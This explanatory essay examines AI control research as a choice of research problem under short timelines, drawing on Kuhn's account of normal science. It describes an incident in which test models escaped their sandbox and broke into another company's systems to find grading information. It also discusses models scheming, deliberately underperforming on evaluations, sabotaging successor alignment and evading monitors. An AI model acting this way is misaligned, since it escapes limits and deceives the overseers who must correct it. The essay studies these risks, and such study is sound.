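# AI control as a choice of research problem under short timelines

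## What AI control is and why its choice of problem is disputed

AI control is a branch of AI safety research that aims to keep outcomes acceptable even if an AI system has the wrong goals and tries to subvert safety measures. Redwood Research, a nonprofit, launched the field under that name around the start of 2024, and several AI companies and the British government now work on it too.

Most earlier research on dangerous AI tried to give systems the right goals. Control researchers start from the possibility that this fails. They concentrate on the first systems useful enough to change what happens afterwards, because they think they can solve the problem for those systems before they arrive, and they leave far stronger systems for later. People who share their worries disagree about whether they chose well, and the disagreement is less about technique than about how to choose a research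 problem when time may be short.

### Alignment and control

A firm that worries about disloyal employees can screen people by checking references, interviewing carefully and hiring only those it trusts. Or it can assume that the screening has missed somebody, and prevent any one disloyal person from emptying the accounts by requiring two signatures for large payments and letting nobody edit the logs.

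Screening corresponds to alignment, which is research on making AI systems have the aims their developers intend, so that they do not try to subvert anything. The second approach corresponds to control. The comparison comes from the field itself. Redwood Research's *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*, an essay that set out the approach for a wide audience, notes that companies plan for compromised employees because they cannot ensure that they have none. Rohin Shah, who leads Google DeepMind's team for alignment and the safety of highly general AI, draws on the same precedent in Fortune's *Google DeepMind unveils plan to protect itself from its own rogue AI* (2026), but cautions that AI differs systematically from people. An AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, might act far faster and on a far larger scale than a rogue employee. A firm also hires from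 a population that it knows to be mostly honest, but nobody has comparable knowledge about AI.

AI companies work on both alignment and control. Redwood Research reasons that an AI plotting against its developers can cause a catastrophe only if both have failed. Alignment researchers have to find out what a system would try to do given the chance, while control researchers have to find out what it could get away with if it tried its hardest. Redwood Research's *AI Control* therefore counts an AI as controlled if it cannot cause damage "even if it is egregiously misaligned".

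The distinction is older than the name, and Transformer's *What I learned roleplaying as a rogue AI*, a report from a 2026 conference on control, traces it to Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which separated "motivation selection" from "capability control". For years people in AI safety also talked about "boxing" an AI. In *AI Control with Buck Shlegeris and Ryan Greenblatt*, Greenblatt, who works at Redwood, told Filan that he dislikes that word because it suggests a very powerful system under extreme restriction. He said that he and his colleague Shlegeris often imagine systems much closer to human ability, with enough freedom to get a lot of work done.

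### The other terms

A system is misaligned when its aims differ from the ones its developers intended. Alignment in this sense concerns motives, not competence or morality. Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* notes that an aligned AI could be too stupid to do what its user wants, or could run a huge phishing campaign for a scammer who asked for one.

Scheming is much narrower. An AI system schemes when it intentionally acts to raise its chance of eventually gaining power while hiding that aim. Much misaligned behaviour is not scheming. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) recounts how, in July 2026, OpenAI models being tested for their hacking skills got round the barriers that cut them off from the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI called these actions misaligned. But the agents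 were looking for information on how OpenAI was grading them, and Paul Christiano, formerly head of safety at the US government's main AI agency, notes that they lacked the ambition to take over, in lectures included in *One of AI’s most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026). Shah and Flynn (2026), in *Securing the future of AI agents*, report that Google DeepMind analysed a million tasks carried out by its coding agents and found that most of the events it flagged did not stem from adversarial intent. Often an agent had misinterpreted something or was too eager to achieve the user's goal, whereas control researchers prepare for a more deliberate opponent.

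Early transformatively useful AI means the first AI systems that can substantially reduce the risk from later systems, for instance by speeding up safety research. Superintelligence means AI far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Much of the dispute is about AI between these two levels, since Redwood concedes that its approach will not work for arbitrarily powerful AI.

A timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach a specified level of capability. It is best given as a probability distribution, because a single date doesn't show how uncertain the forecaster is. Someone with short timelines puts much of the probability in the next few years.

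### Kuhn's picture of research

The vocabulary for judging a choice of problem comes largely from Thomas Kuhn (1922–1996), a physicist turned historian and philosopher of science. In *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) he used "paradigm" in several ways. In the narrower sense that matters for this dispute, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thomas Kuhn*, a paradigm is research so successful that other scientists take it as their model. Lavoisier's use of the balance in chemistry is one of Kuhn's examples. Such an achievement supplies new problems, suggests how to attack them and sets the standard for a good answer. Kuhn called the research that follows from it normal science and compared its problems to puzzles. Like someone doing a crossword, the researcher has good reason to believe that a solution exists and that finding it will depend mainly on skill. In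 a field that has no paradigm yet, competing schools use different procedures and theories and spend much of their energy arguing over fundamentals. They make little collective progress until one school solves the shared problems so impressively that the others join it.

Kuhn's picture does not automatically favour either side of the dispute over control. In his account, scientists doing normal science make progress by committing to their guiding assumptions rather than setting out to test them, and they ignore awkward results or explain them away for as long as they can. A healthy science can therefore look narrow from outside, so narrowness alone does not prove that control researchers chose badly. We also need to know whether they have an achievement behind them that justifies it.

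Alignment research is commonly described as pre-paradigmatic. Dovetail's *Pre-paradigmatic*, a note from a group that works on the theory of AI agents, explains that researchers broadly agree on the cluster of problems they are trying to understand, but have no generally agreed set of concepts, theories and methods for making progress. *A newcomer’s guide to the technical AI safety field* applies the same word to AI safety as a whole. The label deserves some caution, since one participant in *Conversation about paradigms, intellectual progress* remarked that people who use it do not seem to share a precise meaning, and that most do not seem to have read Kuhn.

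Serious researchers still cannot agree on whether the central problem in alignment is mostly solved or mostly untouched, which is roughly how Kuhn described an immature science. In January 2026 David Dalrymple, a programme director at Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, cut his estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction from 40–50% to 5–8%, even assuming no further progress in alignment. Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved* reports this, and also that Adrià Garriga-Alonso quit his safety job because he saw no point in more speculative alignment work. That November, Christiano put the chance of an AI takeover at around 50% if people built AI as fast and as easily as they could. His estimate and Dalrymple's are not comparable, since they concern different events under different conditions.

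It is too early to call control a normal science either. Redwood's first paper on control, *AI Control: Improving Safety Despite Intentional Subversion*, is a candidate for a model achievement, and Redwood has followed it with studies in several other settings. But the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, wrote in its September 2026 recruitment notice, *Control Red Team*, that it remains "largely untested" whether control measures would catch a capable model attempting harm.

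### Who works on control in late 2026

Until fairly recently, AI companies described their safety work mainly as alignment. That has changed, most visibly since summer 2026. In June, Google DeepMind published an AI Control Roadmap, in which the company keeps alignment as its primary defence but also treats its own agents as possible insider threats. In July, OpenAI built a system that monitors the work of a long-running model and can pause it. Anthropic lists control among its alignment team's focus areas. The UK's AI Security Institute has had a Control team for some time because, according to its *Our Research Agenda*, current alignment methods cannot guarantee that an AI's goals match what people intend. Its newer Control Red Team looks for ways past the monitors that Google DeepMind and Anthropic use. Redwood continues its own research and runs a yearly conference.

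A run of accidents is behind much of the recent activity. According to TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, between July and October four companies disclosed roughly thirty accounts of agents taking unauthorised actions during training or testing. In October three US agencies issued voluntary guidance on what they call control incidents. Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker* gives their definition as significant actions by highly capable agents that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight, without instruction from an operator or an adversary.

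The term "control" has broadened as it has spread. Redwood uses it to mean safety against an AI that is trying its best to defeat you. The American definition does not require that intent, and much of what companies now call control would be worth doing even if no AI ever schemed. The term's spread is therefore weak evidence about whether Redwood originally chose a good problem.

### Two readings of the choice

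On one reading, control researchers faced a problem that nobody knew how to begin and, as good scientists do, chose to work on a part of it with a recognisable solution. Greenblatt and Shlegeris defend the choice in much this way, arguing that early transformatively useful AI can be controlled without any fundamental breakthrough.

Support for control has come from people who reject much of the usual case for alarm. AI as Normal Technology's *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss of control incidents*, an essay of September 2026, disputes the assumption that rogue agents are inherently catastrophic. It still concludes that alignment has received by far the most attention and investment, and that an extra unit of investment would be more likely to yield benefits in control. This support is valuable because it does not depend on fear of an imminent takeover. However, the essay endorses something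 slightly different, since it treats control as security for AI agents, with the incidents of 2026 as its leading example. A reader could accept all of it and still doubt that a researcher able to work on the theory of alignment should work on control instead.

The other reading is that deadline pressure led researchers to choose what they could test soon and to neglect foundational questions. The answers to these questions would hold for AI of any strength. Examples are what makes a system's goals stable and how anyone could verify those goals. Researchers often defer such questions, leaving them to later researchers, human or AI, while they work on others. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who then led OpenAI's work on aligning superintelligence, wrote in 2023 that current alignment techniques would not scale to superintelligence and that new breakthroughs were necessary. According to Transformer,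 AI companies have since effectively admitted that they expect to hand much of the safety work to AI.

Some observers also worry that people are becoming complacent about misalignment, though complacency is hard to observe directly. Transformer's conference report describes a potentially dark assumption behind control, that companies will deploy ever more capable models whether or not they are aligned. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *OpenAI shares some alignment problems*, complains that people have come to expect misaligned models and respond only when the misalignment causes a practical problem for deployment. Mowshowitz still calls control a fine extra layer of defence, and the conference report says taking it seriously is better than the alternative.

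### What each reading predicts

Much of what happened in 2026 is consistent with control being either a sound choice of problem or merely a fashionable one. In both cases, we would expect companies to monitor their agents more closely and governments to hire control researchers. Evidence can help decide between the two readings only where they lead to different expectations.

One such place is the research itself. If control consists of puzzles in Kuhn's sense, results should accumulate, with one group's test becoming another's starting point, and researchers should agree on what counts as a failure and report failures when they find them. If urgency has narrowed the field, researchers will be just as active, but they will study whatever is convenient to measure and get no closer to knowing whether their tests carry over to a model that is really scheming. Verma (2026) gives an early warning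 of this sort in *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them*, arguing that companies moved quickly to lock down their agents after the summer while their ability to detect a loss of control lagged behind. This is only weak evidence, because it concerns company practice more than research.

On the first reading, researchers chose control because time was short, so those who came to expect longer timelines would shift effort towards foundational questions. On the second, they would mostly carry on as before, because by then they would have teams and grants to maintain.

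If choosing control was sound, someone is still working on the questions that control researchers put off, and there is a credible way to check the answers AI systems eventually supply. If it was a narrowing, nobody is working on those questions, and the plan is only to hope that later AI will be good at alignment. Christiano's main job is slight evidence that the choice was sound, since he leads the Alignment Research Center, which works on a theoretical backup plan in case today's alignment methods fail completely. But one organisation does not settle much, and it would matter a good deal whether people and money were leaving that kind of work for control.

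The last difference is how researchers treat the limit of control. The founders of control research say that control will no longer work at some level of capability. Researchers who chose a bounded problem should be able to say in advance how they will recognise that level, and should change method when models reach it, whereas researchers whose view had narrowed would keep raising the limit with each new model. The UK institute's research agenda already describes the aim as keeping control sufficient as AI progresses towards "AGI or ASI" (human-level AI or superintelligence). Although this is an ambition, and the agenda predicts that today's minimal measures will fail against far more capable systems, it is a wider target than Redwood's.

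Both readings could be partly right. Each researcher may choose well given what others are doing, and the field may still end up with too few people on the questions that take longest to answer.

Judging the choice of AI control takes the same steps as choosing any research problem under a deadline. The first is to state exactly what control research assumes, aims at and leaves out. The second is to ask whether its problem is solvable as well as urgent. Kuhn's view that scientists progress partly because society does not choose their problems for them is important here. The next steps are to estimate how much time is left, work out who will answer the deferred questions and whether anybody could check the answers, and compare the choice with earlier research done in a hurry. It makes sense to set control's share of the research effort, and to decide what would justify revising it, only after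 these steps.

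## State the choice: what control research assumes, aims at and leaves out

Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris gave their reasons for choosing control in the essay they published with Redwood Research in January 2024. Much of the essay concerns methods, but the argument for working on this problem is short. It goes roughly like this:

1. Powerful AI systems may scheme, and a scheming system would hide its aims and sabotage attempts to test it.
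2. Nobody can yet test reliably whether a capable system is scheming.
3. What a system is able to do is easier to measure than what it wants.
4. Developers can keep early transformatively useful AI under control without any fundamental breakthrough.
5. So control deserves at least about as much investment as alignment.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris mostly use "alignment" in a narrower sense than usual, to mean that a model is not scheming. They are therefore comparing control with efforts to prevent scheming, not with all work on making AI behave well. The conclusion also requires an unlisted assumption, that a great deal depends on the first very useful systems.

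The claim that systems may scheme is modest, and the evidence for it is mixed. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, which tests models for scheming, mentions experiments in *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025) in which models were willing to scheme on behalf of the helpful, harmless and honest values their developers had trained into them. But FAR.AI, a nonprofit that co-hosts Redwood's yearly conference, notes in *ControlConf 2026* (2026) that OpenAI had monitored its internal coding agents and seen other misbehaviour but no scheming. That offers some reassurance about those agents but little about more capable ones, and a competent schemer would try to avoid being detected by such monitoring.

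### Assuming the worst about motives

Suppose a developer watches a new model for a month and it behaves perfectly. A well-meaning model would behave that way, and so would a scheming model that suspected it was being tested. Watching for another month doesn't help much, because more good behaviour would fit both explanations.

Control researchers avoid having to determine which kind of model they have by assuming that it is scheming and asking whether it could succeed. Evaluators look for the most damaging plan that the model could follow, then measure whether it has the skills to carry the plan out. Greenblatt and Shlegeris expect evaluators to be better at finding such plans than the first very useful AIs will be, because evaluators can think for months, know more about the safeguards and can try again after failing, whereas a model may not get another try. FAR.AI's summary of the 2026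 conference gives the same reason for the approach, that it "turns safety into a capabilities question", which is easier to answer by experiment.

Greenblatt and Shlegeris also count it as a success if developers catch a scheming AI in the act. They think clear evidence of a real attempt would make a company much more likely to shut the system down until it had a credible fix. They therefore aim to ensure that no scheming AI causes a catastrophe before somebody catches it, which is a weaker goal than guaranteeing that no AI ever tries.

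Evaluations that assume the worst can still underestimate the risk, because a scheming model might deliberately do badly when evaluators test its skills, and the evaluators might miss the model's best plan for causing harm. Greenblatt and Shlegeris of Redwood guess that if an evaluation puts the chance of catastrophe from a scheming model below 1%, the real chance is probably more like 5% to 20%. This estimate applies only if the model is scheming, so if there is a one in ten chance of that, the overall risk is between 0.5% and 2%. A company that wants to keep the risk near 1% may therefore need to know how likely scheming is, which the worst-case assumption allowed evaluators to set aside. Redwood accepts this and says that experiments on the likelihood of scheming could be quite useful.

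The assumption also leads evaluators to give no credit to safeguards that rely on guesses about how a model works inside or how its training carries over to new situations, since a scheming model might be the exception. Some of these safeguards may still help. Redwood concedes that a company could be safer in practice than its evaluators can demonstrate, though it expects the difference to stay small until the science advances.

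Greenblatt and Shlegeris do not assume the worst about every model. People or other models have to check the suspect model's work, and they were confident that GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, was not capable enough to scheme. They would have been much more pessimistic if they had thought that all models smarter than GPT-3 were secretly working together against their developers. So they need checkers that are weak enough to trust but strong enough to be useful. The checking breaks down once the best models are too far ahead of the people and models that companies can trust, which is the main reason Redwood gives for expecting control to fail with arbitrarily powerful AI.

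Finally, an evaluation designed for the worst case of one danger can miss others. According to *ControlConf 2026*, evaluations are usually built around a schemer whose long-term goal leads all its copies to cooperate in seeking power. Redwood researcher Alex Mallen has drawn attention to what he calls fitness seekers, AIs that mostly care about scoring well on the task in front of them. Such an AI might do sloppy work wherever the work is hard to check. A company could have evidence that the AI can't defeat its safeguards and still know very little about whether the AI's research is any good.

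### Where the deadline enters

The reasoning about motives and abilities doesn't depend on when powerful AI arrives. Short timelines matter for the requirement that control should need no fundamental breakthrough, because nobody can count on a breakthrough arriving in time. Greenblatt and Shlegeris call their strategy "ready-to-go". They note that companies might have to manage scheming soon, and that the research that would make control unnecessary might not succeed even in ten years.

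Greenblatt and Shlegeris say that work on control is much more tractable than work on alignment for reducing the risk from schemers "within the next 8 years", a period that ends around the start of 2032. In a footnote, they explain this with a hypothetical AI company that has two teams, one much more competent than the other. One team has to make scheming as unlikely as possible, and the other has to ensure control. To deal with the risk from powerful AI over those eight years, they would put the better team on control.

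Proponents of control research are saying which work would matter more if dangerous AI arrives by 2032, not forecasting that it will. A researcher who expects it in 2045 could agree with them and still spend a career on alignment.

Redwood expects companies to build AI that is both very dangerous and transformatively useful, perhaps speeding up research thirtyfold, before they build AI that is too capable to control. Control is most valuable in the time between the two. Greenblatt and Shlegeris think it reasonably likely that this period will be too short, for example six months or a year, if companies develop AI as fast as they can.

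Greenblatt and Shlegeris also give an example. Suppose that setting up the safety measures takes three months, and that making all earlier research obsolete would take people thirty years without AI. An AI that speeds up research thirtyfold does that research in one year, so the whole job takes a year and three months. An AI that speeds it up 3,000-fold does the research in a few days, but setup still takes three months. They conclude that a company gains comparatively little by rushing to the stronger and more dangerous system.

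But a job that takes fifteen months doesn't fit into an interval of six to twelve months. The figures are only illustrative, but if they are roughly right, control achieves its aim only if somebody also slows development. Redwood more or less says so, since it hopes that the leading companies can delay building uncontrollable AI for at least several years.

### Hobbhahn's plan and the missing governments

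In January 2025, Hobbhahn wrote a plan for an imagined AI company that expected to build human-level AI by 2027 and would carry out the plan if it caused no more than three months' delay. His own median forecast was that an AI would be able to replace a top researcher at such a company in 2027, and that companies would be running between 10,000 and a million automated researchers in 2028. He thought that even readers who did not share this forecast should give such dates at least a 10% chance, and that this was enough to require a plan.

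He then assumed that little would go right by luck. Alignment research would produce no major breakthrough, and researchers would have somewhat better versions of their existing tools. AI would still be the same basic kind of system. Governments might make some voluntary commitments compulsory, but they would sign no major treaty, and America and Britain would pass no large new law.

On those assumptions, Hobbhahn wanted at least two things. Nobody, including the AI itself, should be able to steal the company's most advanced model, and the first AI to speed up safety research greatly should not be scheming successfully. Control is one way of achieving the second. He treats it as the main defence if people can no longer read and rely on a model's reasoning, and as the backup if they can. Either way, he wanted about a hundred times as much of the kind of work Redwood had been doing, and for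 the companies to do it on their best systems.

He also gives research on the fundamentals a lower priority. In a world of short timelines, he writes, "figuring out the fundamentals first is too risky of a bet". If the dates are right, the AI will arrive before that research is finished. He still wants the research to continue, and he doesn't claim that control will succeed.

Hobbhahn lists several weaknesses in the plan. He calls it a "throw the kitchen sink at the problem" approach with almost no theoretical grounding, and notes that a company unwilling to pause for more than three months might not make the other sacrifices it requires either. He also doubts whether control researchers always choose sensible assumptions. In some versions of their exercises, the people playing the AI know everything the defenders know and will almost certainly win. That may sometimes be the right test, but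 he thinks researchers should work out when.

A commenter who liked the plan objected that it leaves out government action. The commenter described it as a plan for short timelines that assumes governments stay out and the main tools available are technical. A plan centred on governments would contain quite different work, such as demonstrating dangerous capabilities, briefing senior officials and deciding what the other companies should do if one gets far ahead. The commenter thought nobody could be confident that the American government would fail to act in time, and pointed to how quickly the government became interested in AI after ChatGPT.

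This is still unsettled, but the American guidance of October 2026 is voluntary and falls far short of the treaties and major laws that Hobbhahn assumed would not happen.

The objection applies less to Greenblatt and Shlegeris than to Hobbhahn. Greenblatt and Shlegeris suggest that requirements for effective control could become a target of regulation or international agreement. Greenblatt (2025) later sorted strategies by how much political will each one needs, in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*. With strong international cooperation, there might be ten years for safety work. If the American government secures the time, there might be one to three years, and a leading company acting alone might have a lead of two to nine months to use for this work. Plan D, which needs the least political will, relies on a small team inside a company with little support and limited computing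 power. Hobbhahn's three months fall near the bottom of this range, so his plan shows what to do if politics fails but gives no reason to expect that it will.

### The choice in five lines

Anyone choosing a research problem under a deadline can state the choice in five lines. The five lines below are for control as Redwood described it in 2024.

| Line | Question | Answer for control |
| --- | --- | --- |
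| Threat | What harm, and how would it happen? | A scheming AI gets past the safety measures and causes a catastrophe before anyone catches it |
| System | Which systems must the answer work for? | Early transformatively useful AI, but not arbitrarily powerful AI |
| Date | When must the result be ready? | Before those systems arrive; the comparison with alignment covers the eight years to about 2032 |
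| Expected result | What will people have if the work succeeds? | Safeguards that let them use such an AI, with evidence that it could not defeat them |
| What would show it wrong | What finding would change the choice? | The first AI useful enough to matter is already too capable to control at a bearable cost |

The last line is the hardest to fill in from the essay. Redwood names developments that would hurt its case. Early useful AI might do long stretches of reasoning that nobody can read, or might become wildly superhuman at hacking or persuasion before it is much use for anything else. But Redwood doesn't say how much of either would be too much. A firmer test could come from Greenblatt and Shlegeris's guess that when AI has doubled the speed of a company's work, maintaining control will take maybe 10% of the company's resources. If it took half, that would count heavily against the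 choice.

A reliable test for scheming might make control unnecessary, but it would not show that control had been a bad choice for people who had no such test.

The form also helps show where researchers disagree. Someone studying what makes an AI's goals stable would write "AI of any strength" on the system line and might have to leave the date blank. That person and a control researcher can agree about the threat, and even about each other's methods, but still choose different problems.

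Proponents have restated the choice since 2024, and parts of it have changed. *London ControlConf 2025* led with urgency, which addresses the timeline but no other part of the choice. *Announcing ControlConf 2026* kept the original definition but added that the safety of real AI agents was close to depending on control. Several speakers at the 2026 conference used a forecast that gives roughly a one-in-four chance of an automated coder by mid-2028 and of superintelligence by mid-2029. Yet nearly all the keynote speakers agreed that most of the risk still lies in the future, and *ControlConf 2026* warns that work on today's misbehaviour, which mostly isn't scheming, does not transfer cleanly to what comes later.

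The larger change is on the system line. FAR.AI's summary describes two situations in which control most clearly reduces risk. In the first, which is close to Redwood's original problem, an AI that codes better than any human hacks its data centre or sabotages the alignment of its successor. In the second, people have to contain a superintelligence that turns out to be seeking power. The summary reports the views of a whole conference, so it doesn't prove that Greenblatt and Shlegeris have changed their minds. Still, anyone who defends control as modest in scope should say which of these two problems they mean.

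### One direction among several

Shlegeris describes control as one research direction rather than a complete plan, and he and Greenblatt said at the start that it would fail against superintelligence. The most common mistake in judging control is to treat it as a complete plan and conclude from this limit that the research is pointless. John Wentworth makes a better objection in *The Case Against AI Control Research*, that scheming by early systems accounts for little of the total danger.

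However, control needs to be part of a larger plan. In *How useful is “AI Control” as a framing on AI X-Risk?*, a written dialogue, Greenblatt's more sceptical partner pointed out that getting useful work from untrustworthy AIs does not by itself lead to a safe outcome. People would have to use the AIs to solve alignment, to control much smarter systems, or to make it easier for everyone to agree on caution. Greenblatt accepted this summary, and his own similar list of ways forward included working with governments, and using the advantage these AIs confer, to stop anyone from building stronger ones for a long time.

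Greenblatt's discussion partner worried most about the idea that people can wait to make a plan because they will be better placed to make one when the AIs arrive. Greenblatt agreed that people should already have a plan and should start on the work they want the AIs to do. He also guessed that it would be better to severely restrict the growth of AI models immediately, if that were viable.

They did not fully settle whether control might do harm. The sceptic expected companies to use control mainly to get more work on AI capabilities out of their models, which would bring dangerous systems sooner. Greenblatt replied that this could make research on control harmful on balance, but that it gave companies no reason to avoid control. He thought the concern applied less to work that stops an AI from escaping, which does not obviously speed up capabilities research, than to work that only makes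 AIs more useful.

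## Test whether the problem is solvable as well as urgent

People usually justify AI safety research by its urgency. Urgency is a good reason to want an answer, but it doesn't show that anyone can find one. In the last chapter of *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions*, Kuhn (1962) argued that scientists make progress partly because they don't have to choose problems for their urgency.

### Which group solves problems faster

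Kuhn wanted to explain why physics advances more visibly than philosophy or art. He thought part of the difference was only apparent. Every school makes progress by its own standards, and philosophy seems to stand still only because its rival schools always deny that the others have achieved anything. A mature science has few rival schools left. But Kuhn also thought that mature scientists really do solve problems more efficiently. They seldom reopen first principles, and they learn from textbooks, which train them narrowly but very effectively. Society also leaves them alone to an unusual degree, which is what he meant by insulation.

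A scientist in this position writes for colleagues who share her standards, so she can finish one problem and start the next without persuading anyone else. She can also pick problems she has good reason to think she can solve. Engineers, many doctors and most theologians must take on problems that urgently need an answer, whether or not they have the tools. Many social scientists put themselves in a similar position when they defend a study of racial discrimination or the business cycle chiefly by how much solving the problem would benefit society. Kuhn asks, but does not answer, whether we should expect these social scientists or natural scientists to solve problems faster.

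Michael Polanyi, a chemist turned philosopher, argued in *The Republic of Science* that scientists coordinate best by adjusting to one another, roughly as buyers and sellers do, and that central direction would bring progress almost to a halt. He was worried about an authority that assigns problems. Kuhn's point also applies to people who freely choose problems based on urgency, which is closer to the case of control, since nobody ordered Redwood to work on it.

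Kuhn was comparing speeds, though, and his scientists are fast partly because they need not solve any problem in particular. In an earlier chapter, *Normal Science as Puzzle-solving*, he accepts that a good puzzle need not have an important answer. The most pressing problems, such as a cure for cancer or the design of a lasting peace, are often not puzzles, largely because they may have no solution. He compares them to a jigsaw whose pieces come at random from two different boxes. Somebody might fit the pieces together, but failing wouldn't show a lack of skill. Kuhn adds that a paradigm can even keep scientists away from socially important problems that they cannot state with its concepts and instruments. AI safety may be unable to set such problems aside the way a science without a deadline can.

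Kuhn didn't draw up a checklist, but four tests follow fairly directly from the two chapters:

- Do researchers have reason to expect that a solution exists?
- Do they agree on what would count as a solution?
- Do they already have the tools to look for it?
- Do their colleagues judge the result, rather than the public or whoever pays for the work?

### Control on the four tests

The problem is certainly solvable for some AI systems, because any sensible safeguard will hold a weak enough AI. Redwood accepts that no safeguard will hold an arbitrarily strong one, so the limit lies somewhere between. Nobody knows whether any AI below that limit would be useful enough to matter. If none would be, control researchers cannot get an AI that is both useful and controllable. Greenblatt and Shlegeris have respectable reasons for expecting that some AI will be both, but their arguments are about systems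 that nobody had built when they wrote, rather than generalisations from similar problems already solved.

Agreement on what counts as a solution is a stricter requirement than it sounds. Kuhn points out that a child who scatters jigsaw pieces into an attractive picture has not solved the jigsaw. A physicist who builds an instrument to measure wavelengths of light has to show from optical theory that its readings are wavelengths. If he can't, his colleagues may conclude that he has measured nothing. Control researchers can stage an attack on their safeguards many times and agree on how often it succeeded, but they cannot yet show that the success rate predicts how a real schemer would fare. Redwood guesses that the real risk may be 5% to 20% when the measured risk is below 1%. Hobbhahn's complaint about attackers who know everything the defenders know suggests that some of the rules of the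 exercise are also unsettled.

Kuhn claimed in an essay in *Criticism and the Growth of Knowledge* (ed. Lakatos and Musgrave, 1970) that a puzzle-solving enterprise can exist only if its members share criteria for when a puzzle is solved. Control researchers share such criteria for the exercise, but not yet for the danger it models.

Control's strongest point on solvability is that researchers already have tools for working on it: AI models to experiment on, people who can play the attacker, and decades of ordinary practice in computer security. This is hardly surprising, because Greenblatt and Shlegeris picked a problem that should need no fundamental breakthrough. The main qualification is that today's models are stand-ins for the systems that matter.

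Control does worst on the criterion of who judges the work. Kuhn describes a strong unwritten rule against appealing to heads of state or the general public in scientific matters. Control researchers regularly have to appeal to governments and companies, because even a safeguard that impresses colleagues protects nobody until a company installs it. Some of them also work for the companies whose models they test. This gives them access that outsiders lack, but their employers have a stake in hearing that the safeguards work.

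### Verifying a system's goals on the same tests

It is harder to judge whether the foundational problem of verifying an AI's goals is solvable. Researchers with access to a model can inspect every number inside it, which nobody can do with a human brain. That gives some reason for hope, but it doesn't guarantee a method for interpreting the numbers, and there may be nothing inside a neural network that corresponds neatly to a goal. And because the answer has to hold for AI of any strength, researchers can't make the problem easier by setting the strongest systems aside, as control researchers did.

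They also don't agree on what would count as success, whereas control researchers at least know what a successful attack would look like. A detector might read a model's internal activity, label its statements honest or deceptive, and get every test case right. But to score it, researchers would need cases in which they already knew the answer, so they would probably have arranged the deceptions themselves. The perfect score wouldn't show whether the detector would catch a lie that nobody arranged, which is a worse form of the wavelength problem.

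Kuhn gives two historical cases that suggest how such work might turn out. Physicists observed peaks in the scattering of electrons before anybody had a theory to explain them. Later they realised that the peaks indicated the electron's wavelength, redesigned the apparatus and obtained a real measurement. Eighteenth-century experimenters measured electrical attraction with a pan balance, but their results were neither consistent nor simple, and nobody could connect them to the rest of electrical research. Early results about the goals of AI systems could turn out like either case, and the people producing them cannot tell which.

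The missing tools are mainly conceptual. The word "goal" normally describes people and animals, and researchers have not settled what it should mean for a neural network. Finding a usable meaning is the theorist's whole job, but Kuhn would call it the work of a field that has no paradigm yet, and he thought such fields made little collective progress.

Researchers on this question are somewhat more insulated from outside demands, since no company needs their answer to release its next model, but they face much more disagreement from one another. Kuhn's scientist has hardly any rival schools to answer, whereas someone who publishes a theory of AI goals will meet colleagues who reject its starting point.

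### Urgency chose the field and solvability chose the problem

The founders of control research chose their problem first by urgency and then by solvability, whereas Kuhn's contrast suggests that researchers choose by one or the other. Greenblatt and Shlegeris began studying scheming because they feared a catastrophe within years, which is the kind of justification that Kuhn associates with social scientists. Within that field they then looked for a part that people could finish with existing tools, as a physicist would. Similarly, a doctor might go into cancer research because cancer kills people and then spend her career on one tumour that responds to drugs she already has. This would be evasive only if she claimed to be curing cancer.

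Rough arithmetic shows when this is a sensible way to choose. Suppose one problem accounts for 10% of the total danger and researchers have an even chance of solving it. Working on it removes 5% of the danger on average. Another problem accounts for 60% of the danger, but the chance of solving it is one in fifty, so working on it removes 1.2% on average. Working on the smaller problem therefore removes about four times as much danger. But if the chance of solving the larger one is really one in ten, working on it removes 6% on average, and it becomes the better choice.

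These figures are invented, but they show where the argument is weak. The case for choosing the solvable problem depends heavily on how unlikely researchers are to solve the alternative, and that is the probability people know least about. Researchers can estimate their chance of solving a puzzle from experience with similar puzzles. They have no such experience with a problem that isn't yet a puzzle, so an estimate of one in fifty is about as hard to defend as one in ten.

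### A restriction in place of a paradigm

In Kuhn's account, scientists expect to solve a new problem because it resembles a past achievement that they use as a model. Redwood's first paper on control has been such a model, to a small degree, for later studies. But control researchers expect to succeed mostly because they restrict the problem to AI of limited capability.

As Schindler notes in *Normal Science*, Kuhn thought the success of a new paradigm was at first largely a promise, based on selected and incomplete examples, and that scientists then worked to fulfil it. By that standard, the fact that AI control is mostly promise in 2026 does not count against it.

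Kuhn's comparison of astronomy with astrology, in the volume edited by Lakatos and Musgrave, gives a more useful test. The same people often practised both, and both made predictions that failed. When an astronomer's prediction failed, he could recheck the old observations, make new ones or adjust the theory, and each gave him a puzzle to work on. An astrologer could easily explain a failed forecast, since few people knew the exact moment of their birth and the astronomical tables were poor. But a failure had so many possible causes that no single one helped him improve his methods. Kuhn thought medicine had been in much the same condition until little more than a century before he wrote, with rules for doctors to apply but no puzzles for them to solve.

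Like the astronomer in this comparison, researchers who run control exercises can learn from failure. If the attackers win, the defenders can review what happened, change a safeguard and run the exercise again. Real use is less instructive, because a month without incidents has too many possible explanations.

The restriction also has a weakness that a paradigm in astronomy does not, because the problem of control changes whenever a company trains a stronger model. For about sixty years after Newton published his laws, scientists could not derive the moon's observed motion from them, and some proposed changing the law of gravity. The rest kept to Newton's laws, and Kuhn reports that in 1750 one of these scientists worked out how to apply them successfully. They could wait that long because the moon moved in the same way in 1750 as it had in 1690. In control, a safeguard that was adequate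 last year may not be adequate now, and there may eventually be a model for which no safeguard is adequate.

So the restriction is good enough for a researcher deciding what to work on, who needs only a fair chance of success. A company deciding whether to use a particular model needs more, because it has to know which side of the limit that model falls on, and it can be confident that the limit exists without knowing this.

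### Kuhn had no recipe for young fields

Kuhn was describing mature sciences, but he also meant his account to guide scientists, including in how they choose problems. When the philosopher Paul Feyerabend asked whether his remarks were descriptions or prescriptions, Kuhn answered that people should read them as both. He reasoned that if he had a theory of why science works, it must have implications for how scientists should behave.

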